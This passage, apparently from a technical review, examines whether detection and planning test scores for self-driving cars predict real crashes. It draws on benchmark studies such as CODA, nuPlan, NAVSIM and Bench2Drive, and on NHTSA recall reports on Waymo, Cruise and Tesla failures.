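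To judge whether such distances are long enough, one can use a formula from Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. A car traveling at s km/h, with a reaction time of r seconds and a road friction of f, needs this many meters to stop:

s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is 26 meters on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 51 meters on wet asphalt (0.25). On the rainy night, none of the five detectors was reliable at 51 meters for either target. The comparison is rough because the reliable distance averages over strict and lenient requirements. The detectors were also general-purpose, used one camera, and had no training on driving footage from the track, so a driving company's software should do better.

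### Five detectors that missed the same sign

Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested how well five camera detectors recognized a stop sign as a car approached it. Most of the tests were simulated, with 972 combinations of weather, sun position and obstruction, followed by 1,056 harsher ones. Fog and a low sun impaired the detectors most, but they could also fail in clear weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, their average confidence was about zero at the stopping distance of 26 meters and did not pass the required 0.75 until the car was within 14 meters.

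In a test with a real car at 25 mph, a person partly blocked the sign. All five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 meters. At 10 mph they detected it from 28 meters away, but when the car was 10 meters away, their average confidence suddenly dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 before recovering.

The study does not report whether the detectors with better clean scores did better in this test. Its most useful result is that the five detectors agreed when they were wrong, so a car that treats disagreement between detectors as a warning would have had none at 25 mph. They may have agreed partly because all five were trained on the same collection of photographs, COCO, and shared training data tends to produce shared mistakes. The sign may also have been too well hidden for any detector using that camera.

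### Objects outside the class list

A pedestrian in fog is hard to see, but "pedestrian" is still on the detector's list. A loose tire on a highway usually is not, and the way detectors learn makes this worse. During training, every region of an image has a correct answer, which is either a class on the list or "background". If a training image happens to show a tire, nobody has drawn a box around it, so the correct answer for that region is "background". The training loss there is

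−ln p

If a detector's class list doesn't include tires, its training loss on a tire is lowest when it is certain that nothing is there, so it learns to ignore tires. Better light or a sharper camera would help it find a pedestrian, but might only make it more certain that a tire is background. More training images with the same class list would not help it detect tires either.

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a test set of unfamiliar objects drawn from three driving datasets. It has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects that could block the car's path, including dogs, strollers and many traffic cones and barriers. More than 90% of the objects fall outside the usual lists of classes. The main score is recall averaged over a range of IoU thresholds. Precision would be misleading because only the unusual objects are labeled, so a correct box around an ordinary car would count as a false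 alarm.

The best detector had a recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on its original dataset. The score is low partly because predicted boxes had to match the true ones closely. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the highest recall was 25.2%. For most of the scenes, Li and colleagues had also used an existing detector to discard objects it could already find, so the remaining ones were harder by design, much as with ImageNet-A.

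CODA also contains difficult examples of familiar classes, such as an oddly shaped truck. The detector RetinaNet, trained on the driving collection BDD100K, had a recall of 27.5% on familiar classes and 9.7% on new ones. The detector therefore seems to miss objects partly because their classes are new, and not only because the examples are difficult, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

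For detectors trained on Waymo's public driving data, the order by clean AP reverses completely on CODA. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | AP, Waymo | Recall, Waymo | Recall, CODA | Recall, CODA, at most 10 boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN with a Swin backbone | 44.2 | 49.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.6 | 48.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.9 | 47.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
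| Deformable DETR | 40.4 | 49.8 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.7 | 47.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 38.8 | 49.8 | 10.1 | 4.7 |

These results suggest that clean AP is a poor guide to recall on unknown objects, at least among detectors of similar quality. They don't show that better detectors are worse at finding strange objects, because the reversal disappears when one ranks the detectors by clean recall instead of AP, or allows each only ten boxes per image. A detector that draws more boxes covers more strange objects by accident, but the extra boxes lower its precision on ordinary scenes. The reversal also did not occur among detectors trained on either of the other two datasets, where higher clean AP went with slightly higher recall on CODA.

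Road-anomaly benchmarks instead require a network to mark every pixel that belongs to no known class. Most of the ones Li and colleagues describe are artificial or small. Fishyscapes pastes objects from the web onto street scenes, StreetHazards uses computer graphics, and one collection of real anomalies has only 60 scenes. BDD-Anomaly is larger, but the objects labeled as anomalies are trains and motorcycles. A network might do well on such tests by detecting the edges of a pasted object, or because a motorcycle looks like a bicycle, and still miss a tire. Two methods of this general type found 18% and 22% of the large unusual objects in CODA's KITTI scenes, compared with 8% for Faster R-CNN.

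### Whether broader training removes the problem

Longer class lists help somewhat. The detectors trained on BDD100K, which has the longest list of the three training sets, did best on CODA's new classes. But no list can cover every object that might appear on a road. Another approach is to let the detector label objects as "unknown". ORE, which can do this, had an overall recall of 8.3% on CODA, compared with 6.8% for Faster R-CNN, but it found only 3.4% of the objects in new classes. It also needed extra labeled data to learn to distinguish unknown objects from background.

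Open-vocabulary detectors accept any object name as text, so a user can ask for "tire" even if nobody drew boxes around tires in the driving data. This removes part of the cause of failures on unfamiliar objects, but someone still has to think of the word or use a vague one such as "obstacle". CODA's 2022 results include no detector of this type, so they may understate what current systems can do.

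Training on captioned images did not reliably protect such detectors from bad weather. Jiang and colleagues tested GLIP and Grounding DINO, which take text prompts, with the word "car". On the rainy night, GLIP detected cars reliably out to 62% of its clear-day distance, but Grounding DINO did so only to 32%, about the same as YOLOX, which detects a fixed list of object types. This fits the earlier finding that three open-vocabulary detectors lost substantial accuracy on paintings, sketches and weather images. Newer work such as *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) tests detectors built on broadly trained vision models, but it uses KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. The objects in those benchmarks are familiar and only the sensor data are worse, so good results would not show that a detector can notice an unfamiliar object such as a tire.

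### Whether cameras, lidar and radar fail together

If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But bad weather can affect both sensors. Suppose it is foggy 5% of the time, each sensor independently misses 20% of pedestrians in fog, and neither misses anyone otherwise. Each still misses 1% on average, but both miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2% of cases, which is 20 times as often. Because each sensor's average is the same in both situations, a tester has to count the people whom both miss to tell them apart.

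Cameras and lidar have different weaknesses. Cameras need light, and glare or snow can hide an object from them. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but it needs objects to reflect that light back. In fog, the light reflected from an object at distance d weakens by a factor of e^(−2αd), where α is larger in denser fog. If α is 0.02 per meter, a car 50 meters away returns only 14% as much light as it would in clear air, and the lidar may record the stronger reflection from the fog instead. Kong and colleagues also simulated wet roads, which weaken the reflection from the ground, and dark-colored vehicles, which return too few points.

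Lidar can also be used to detect an object without classifying it. To find candidates for CODA, Li and colleagues removed the ground from the lidar data, grouped the remaining points into objects, and used camera images to discard buildings, plants and familiar road users. They had chosen the objects in the KITTI scenes without this method, and there it found 45% of the large unusual ones, more than five times the share that Faster R-CNN found. This suggests that part of the problem is the class list, not what the sensors can detect.

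Combining the sensors in one network does not guarantee that one will make up for the other's errors. In Dong's KITTI tests, the two detectors that used both sensors did worse in fog than all six that used lidar alone, but on nuScenes the combined detectors did better in fog than the lidar-only ones. Xie and colleagues tested BEVFusion, which combines both sensors. With darkened camera images, it scored 0.679, slightly below the 0.693 of a version trained on lidar alone.

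When Xie and colleagues removed most of the lidar data, keeping only the points in front of the car, BEVFusion's mean AP fell from 0.685 to 0.079, even though all its cameras still worked. A version trained on cameras alone scored 0.356. The combined network had evidently learned to depend so heavily on lidar that it could not use its cameras well when most of the lidar data was missing.

Radar should add more protection in fog, since its waves pass through droplets much better than light does, but it captures a scene in much less detail. The cars in both the rain and stop-sign experiments carried radar and lidar, but the researchers scored only detectors that used the camera.

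## Simulated driving and whether better test scores mean fewer crashes

A detector's brief miss may never affect the planner, because the tracking program in a driving stack usually keeps track of an object for a moment after the detector loses it. Missing a car parked on the other side of the road may not change the plan either. But a brief miss can be fatal if it happens just as the planner is computing whether to turn across oncoming traffic.

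To see how test scores relate to crashes, researchers use closed-loop testing, in which the software drives in a simulator and each action changes what the car encounters next. Open-loop testing is much cheaper. The tester compares the software's outputs on recorded data with labels, or with what a human driver did, and the outputs never move the car.

### How small errors build up

Suppose that a planner chooses the car's next position ten times a second and always errs by 1 centimeter to the left. In an open-loop test, every decision starts from the human driver's recorded path, so the measured error is always 1 centimeter. In a closed-loop test, the car starts each step from wherever its last decision left it. If it is already a distance d from the path, its next distance is

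(1 + a) · d + 1 cm

where a describes how the planner responds to being off the path. Three invented planners with the same open-loop error end up in very different places.

| Response to being off the path | a | Distance from the path after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a tenth of the deviation at each step | −0.1 | 10 cm |
| Leaves the deviation as it is | 0 | 1.5 m |
| Increases the deviation by 3% at each step | 0.03 | 28 m |

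The third planner creates its own distribution shift. Its errors take the car to positions that human drivers rarely reached, so the recordings contain little that could teach it to recover. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the two kinds of test also disagree because open-loop tests often penalize a sensible plan that differs from the human's and usually leave out how other road users would react.

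Detection scores avoid part of this problem. A pedestrian has one true position, but there may be several good ways to drive around them.

### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether cars crash less when their detectors have better test scores. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave 16 detectors. They then ran each detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the same tracker, planner and controller. The driving system received the lane and the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so it needed the detector only for other road users. They tested every detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic.

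The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. All correlations are absolute values.

| Score | What it measures | Collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | Average precision based on distance between box centers, plus errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.907 | 0.852 |
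| Average precision | Objects found and false alarms | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average orientation similarity | Average precision with weight on correct headings | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement error | How far the planned path moves when detected objects replace the true ones | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Final displacement error | The same, at the end of the path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. Many collisions probably happen because the stack misses something directly in front of the car. The correlation with the driving score fell. They attribute this to the weighting, which favors cautious cars that complete less of the route.

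This is good evidence that fewer ordinary detection errors can mean fewer crashes. The result is also useful in practice, because computing the scores took about four minutes, while driving all the routes with one detector took three days. Surprisingly, the two measures based on the planner's own output predicted collisions worst, possibly because they average over every frame when only a few frames determine whether the car crashes.

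The result has several limits. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and another might depend on different features of the detected objects. They tested only sixteen detectors, some of which were versions of the same design and so not independent. Even with sixteen independent detectors, a correlation of 0.903 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.97. The detection scores also came from the same drives as the collisions, so the study does not show whether a score from one city predicts crashes in another. Each detector drove only about 54 km, so correlations this high are possible only if collisions were common.

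### Planners that imitate humans well and drive badly

The evidence is much less encouraging for planners. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. Choosing the test data and error measure well made the correlation between prediction error and driving performance considerably stronger.

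Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, even found a negative relation between open-loop and closed-loop scores. They used nuPlan, a simulator that turns recordings of real traffic into 15-second scenarios and gives the planner the true positions of all objects. The open-loop score, which runs from 0 to 100, falls as the planned path departs from the human driver's over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score, on the same scale, is higher for progress, comfort and safe distances, and usually drops to zero for a scenario in which the car causes a collision.

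| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

Among the first six planners, the two scores have a rank correlation of about −0.77. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, dates from 2000. It follows the center of a lane and sets the car's acceleration by a single formula:

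acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the target gap, while a and δ are constants chosen by hand. A planner using this formula drove better than every learned planner in the comparison.

PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the center line of the lane and the car's own recent motion. It had the best open-loop score of the seven, though it has no information about other road users and so cannot respond to a pedestrian in its path. In one closed-loop scenario, it began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. In the same scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road.

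PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without its driving improving. Dauner and colleagues took the plans of PDM-Closed and let a network change only the part after the first two seconds. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, but the car drove exactly as before because the simulated controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan. When the network could change the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

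The negative correlation probably depends on this mix of planners. The four learned planners are at one end and the two rule-based ones at the other, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two types. PDM-Closed also has an advantage because it chooses among 15 candidate paths with a scoring rule much like nuPlan's own. The simulated traffic follows IDM and is unrealistically passive. Even with these caveats, the PDM-Hybrid result counts against using eight-second displacement error as a measure of driving.

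### A safety-based score for eight systems

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, judges a four-second plan by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the human's path. It simulates the plan among recorded traffic, which does not react, and combines five measures:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

The scores measure whether the car avoids causing a collision (NC), whether it stays on the drivable road (DAC), how much time it leaves before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C), and progress along the route (EP).

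*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores for eight end-to-end systems with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. The table also includes the paper's comparison for displacement error, which covers seven systems under a stricter version of the Bench2Drive rules.

| Open-loop measure | Systems | Rank correlation with driving score |
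|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM combined score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road (DAC) | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions (NC) | 8 | 0.45 |

A smaller displacement error is better, so −0.36 means that systems with lower error tended to drive slightly better. With seven systems, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The seven pairs of scores that Wang and colleagues list give an even weaker rank correlation, about −0.14.

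Displacement error may still identify very bad planners. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of Bench2Drive results in which the system with by far the largest error, 3.64 meters, also had the lowest driving score, 18. The error was less informative among better systems. The paper's own system had an error of 0.97 meters and a driving score of 65, while UniAD-Base had a smaller error, 0.73 meters, but a lower score, 46.

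The weak result for avoiding collisions is hard to interpret because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure, which leaves little room to tell them apart. With only eight systems, a rank correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of very roughly −0.4 to 0.9, and one of 0.90 has an interval of about 0.5 to 0.98. These data therefore cannot establish that progress predicts the driving score better than avoiding collisions does. The driving score is also not a count of crashes, and it can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same system.

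SafeDrive had the best collision measure but came fifth in driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say brought penalties for driving too slowly. But they also write that the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight systems reports slow driving separately from the driving score, so those penalties may not explain the ranking. They also suggest that small delays build up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little in NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and eventually run out of time.

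### One design at many sizes

These comparisons mix systems that differ in design, sensors and training data. In a Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead varied the size of one design and the amount of training. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers and trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to forecast how road users would move. With more training computation, the networks gave higher probability to what road users actually did and made smaller displacement errors.

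The researchers then gave networks from this series a little extra training so that they could drive a car along a given route, and ran them in 30-second simulations. The number of failed scenarios, η, fell as training computation, C, increased, roughly following

η = a · C^b + K

where b is negative and K is the number of failures that would remain however much computation they used. For this design, then, better open-loop scores did go with better closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that the computation they used covers too narrow a range to establish a power law.

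A scenario counted as a failure if the car crashed, made much more progress than the human driver had, or made much less. The published curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it does not show how fast crashes alone declined. The researchers also adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive, which removed one of the differences that complicate other comparisons.

No single experiment has shown that this relation fails between designs. The Waymo study, which Wang and colleagues cite as showing such a failure, tested only one design. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest, but do not show, that differences in design and training could explain why earlier studies found no relation. This is plausible and fits the image benchmarks, where changing a network's size or length of training moved it along the line. It also fits the earlier example with two cues, where networks that relied equally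 on a misleading cue but differed in skill lay on a rising line. A company can therefore trust an open-loop score more when comparing sizes of one network than when choosing between designs.

### Better forecasts with different planners

In a modular driving system, the planner acts on forecasts of how other road users will move. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) measured the error of three networks' forecasts on ID data, on OOD data from nuPlan, and during closed-loop driving in 50 nuPlan scenarios chosen because the car had to interact with other road users. The error is the average distance, in meters, between the true path and the closest of six forecast paths. They also made a smaller version of each network.

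The simple planner uses only the most probable forecast, while the contingency planner prepares for several at once and delays committing to one.

| Forecasts | ID error | OOD error | Error while driving | Crashes in 50, simple planner | Crashes in 50, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 7 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
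| MTR | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 6 | 4 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.07 | 7 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 8 | 1 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 7 | 2 |

The six networks ranked in nearly the same order by forecasting error on all three kinds of data, although the errors grew in the interactive scenarios. The number of crashes did not follow that order. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini had one crash and MTR had four, even though MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters and a slightly larger ID error.

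A difference of three crashes in 50 scenarios is well within chance, so it does not show that smaller networks are safer. The planner had a clearer effect. The contingency planner crashed less often than the simple one with every set of forecasts, and the simple planner crashed six times even with perfect forecasts. Some of these crashes may be artificial, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not brake for the car.

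This makes Schreier and colleagues' use of a single planner a more serious limit. If two planners can crash very different numbers of times when given the same forecasts, they may also respond differently to the same missed objects.

The contingency planner got a higher overall nuPlan score with the learned forecasts than with crude ones based only on each road user's current motion. Beyond that level of accuracy, stability seemed to matter more for the simple planner. Autobot's forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, and the simple planner scored lowest with the two Autobot networks.

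### What a network represents before a crash

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside driving networks for the errors that precede crashes. One network had learned by copying human drivers and another by trial and error in a simulator. Both drove better with more training data.

The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Here, the probes predicted where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. If a probe succeeds, the network holds that information in an easily readable form. Before collisions, information about the area close to the car became clearly stronger only in the last second, too late for effective avoidance.

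This suggests why a network can score well on average and still crash. But the analysis compares the moments before crashes only with ordinary driving, not with the same network's near misses, so it can't rule out that late recognition is also common in encounters that end safely. The network trained by trial and error crashed so rarely that many areas around the car had too few cases to analyze.

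Jeon and colleagues then altered what the networks represented about another vehicle. The driving plan, as read by a second probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the first network and 37 of 58 for the second. In most cases, the researchers had made the network forecast a conflict that was not there. Only 16 cases for the first network and 5 for the second involved correcting a mistaken forecast. The results support a causal link from forecasts to plans, but they are weaker evidence that better forecasts would have prevented the crashes.

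In another test, they removed all other vehicles from the simulation, and both networks left the road more often, though driving should have become easier. The training recordings nearly always contained traffic, and the networks had apparently come to depend on it as a cue.

### Common crashes and rare ones

Average scores can predict crashes that are frequent in a simulator, at least when the rest of the stack stays the same. The experiments contain too little driving to show whether the scores also predict rare crashes. Schreier and colleagues' study covered about 864 km of driving across all 16 detectors. A failure that causes one crash every 100,000 km would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing. The correlation of 0.955 could be just as high even if the best detector missed every person lying in the road.

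Some of the planning studies could not include such a failure. nuPlan gives the planner the true positions of road users, so a planner tested there never has to handle a pedestrian the detector missed.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, show that a high detection score does not rule out a crash. They modeled the typical errors of a modern detector and adjusted a simulated driving stack until 100 random samples of those errors caused no collision in any of their scenarios. When they searched for harmful errors, they still found sequences that made the car crash. Most of these sequences had better detection scores than 99% of the detector's real outputs because the errors were small or brief, but their timing led to crashes.

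The crashes usually disappeared when the researchers changed the errors slightly at random, so the error sequences that cause crashes may be very rare. But even if 100 samples produce no crash, the crash rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be far too high for a car. Searching directly for rare crashes can reveal how they happen, but Sadeghi and colleagues could not estimate how often these errors would occur on a real road.

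## Misperceptions by vehicles on public roads

Outsiders learn of misperceptions on public roads only from what companies report or somebody films, whereas researchers using a simulator can count every object a detector misses and every crash that follows. US companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate a suspected defect. A company that recalls its driving software also files a description of what went wrong. These documents don't give the share of pedestrians, vehicles or signs that the software misses in ordinary or unfamiliar conditions, so no public study can correlate the two error rates for cars in use.

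A crash report by itself explains little. In May 2024 a Waymo robotaxi hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. The copy of the official report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the car's speed (8 mph) and which side of the alley the pole was on, with the street names removed. Waymo gave an explanation about three weeks later, when it filed a recall. Recall reports have a space for the cause of the defect, but in all seven discussed below the companies left it blank or marked it "not reported" and described the mechanism elsewhere on the form, in varying detail.

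NHTSA apparently lacks the error rates too. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how many miles Tesla's cars had covered each month with the system on. The answers would permit something close to a comparison of the system's ID and OOD performance, although the letter allows that Tesla may never have measured these distances. In August the agency gave Tesla more time for some of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

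### Koopman's four kinds of edge case

Engineers often call the situations that defeat a self-driving car edge cases. Koopman described four kinds in 2026:

- conditions that fall between familiar ones, such as a damp road for software trained only on dry roads and rainy ones;
- conditions far outside the training data, such as a flood;
- things too rare to have appeared in the data, such as a stop sign for crossing fighter jets, which he has seen at naval air stations;
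- new combinations of familiar things, such as a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. Heavy parkas are an edge case for software trained only in summer. By this definition, he says, any mistake the software makes is an edge case unless the equipment is faulty.

The obvious objection to Koopman's definition is that no crash could count against the claim "edge cases cause robotaxi failures". Koopman expects some people to object, but he thinks their real disagreement is about whether better training is possible. His definition is useful for answering a company that dismisses a failure as a rare event, but less so for finding causes, because in several of the failures below the software had detected everything it needed to.

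### Eight failures in the regulator's files

The table covers seven recalls and one investigation. The vehicle numbers show how many cars had the software in question, not how many failed.

| Failure | Vehicles | Known events | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus (2023) | 300 | 1 collision | Prediction |
| Waymo, towed pickup (2023) | 444 | 2 collisions | Prediction |
| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | 672 | 1 collision | Estimate of damage, and the map |
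| Waymo, chains and gates (2022–2024) | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Detection or response |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | 3,067 | 12 citations | Prediction and priorities |
| Waymo, flooded road (2026) | 3,791 | 1 car failed to stop | Planning |
| Waymo, freeway construction (2026) | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | Recognition or priorities |
| Tesla, glare, fog and dust (2023 onward) | 2.4 million | 9 crashes, 1 fatal | Detection |

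In March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that the hidden front would keep moving and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

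The car could have hit this bus even if its detector had scored perfectly on it. The mistake depended on the software having detected the front section, so a simpler program that tracked only the rear might have braked in time. Cruise had introduced the faulty code ten weeks earlier and reported no other collision from it. The company gave no figures for near misses, so outsiders can't tell whether its cars had already been braking late behind other buses.

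In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare. But all cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a rare input that causes an error in one car will probably cause the same error in the next. Better average forecasts of ordinary traffic would probably not have helped, since ordinary vehicles very rarely travel at an angle to the direction they face.

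NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for the car to hit the utility pole. The map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface, and the perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. The pole was in the car's path because the car was pulling over, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and asks how such a score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road testing. One possible answer is that a wrong score has no visible effect until the planned path leads to a pole.

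A lower everyday error rate might have helped in this case. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions holds on one in 20 approaches to a pole, independently of the others. All four would then coincide once in 160,000 approaches, and halving the rate of wrong damage scores would halve the number of crashes. But if the software gave nearly all wooden poles a low score, the error was systematic, and an error rate averaged over all objects would hardly have revealed it. Waymo did not report how often the scores were wrong.

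NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions between Waymo vehicles and barriers such as chains and gates from December 2022 to December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo says it had already identified the weakness and was working on updates when NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024. A closed list of object classes could cause software to miss such barriers, but Waymo attributes the collisions to either how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without saying which was more common. Collecting reports of minor incidents can evidently expose a weakness before anyone is hurt. Since no serious collision followed, the 16 cases don't show how well minor collisions predict serious ones.

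### School buses and the limits of more data

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the failures that led to Waymo's December 2025 recall, the cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. The software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that release, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking a priority vehicle and moved the car.

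Perfect detection of school buses would not have prevented this. But a milder version occurred on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it without getting a citation. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. The first citation came three days later.

Waymo installed a correction in all its cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations from this behavior, the last on November 14. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, according to an email to Waymo from NHTSA's Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. The district's lawyer, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, wrote that five of them happened after Waymo's November 5 letter offering reassurance about its updates. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have had the correction.

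The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident with a different cause. On a clear, dry January morning in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The driving conditions were very ordinary, and stopping to get help was a sensible response to uncertainty. Koopman warns that the software usually has no way to correct a remote assistant's mistake.

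Koopman also uses the school buses as evidence that training on an edge case may not fix it. He cites a March 2026 WIRED article, which reported that a school district had tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He says the reason is still unclear, but speculates that once end-to-end networks have learned a bad behavior, they are hard to correct with new data.

Waymo's account of the recall describes a conflict between two goals, waiting for the school bus and getting out of the way, rather than a perception error. The company resolved the conflict by making the software prioritize waiting. More footage of school buses would not necessarily change how the software ranks those goals, and it would not correct a remote assistant's mistakes. The episode is therefore good evidence that extra data did not quickly stop the violations, but weak evidence that retraining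 cannot repair a perception error.

Whether the correction worked is still in dispute. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the correction covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Both statements can be true, but schools closed for the summer during that period, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

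Even the number of incidents is uncertain. Education Week (2026) reports nine incidents in Atlanta since May 2025, while St-Pierre reports six. If any of the nine happened before the August 2025 release, that release cannot have caused it.

### Floodwater and closed lanes

Koopman gives a flood as an example of a condition far outside the training data, but perception did not fail when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. A lower rate of missed objects would not have changed the outcome. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

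In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco in May. It says that in the May events the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better recognition of signs and cones would have helped only with the first of these problems.

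Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software in June and then resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a second recall of this kind followed within days. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo has no final remedy yet.

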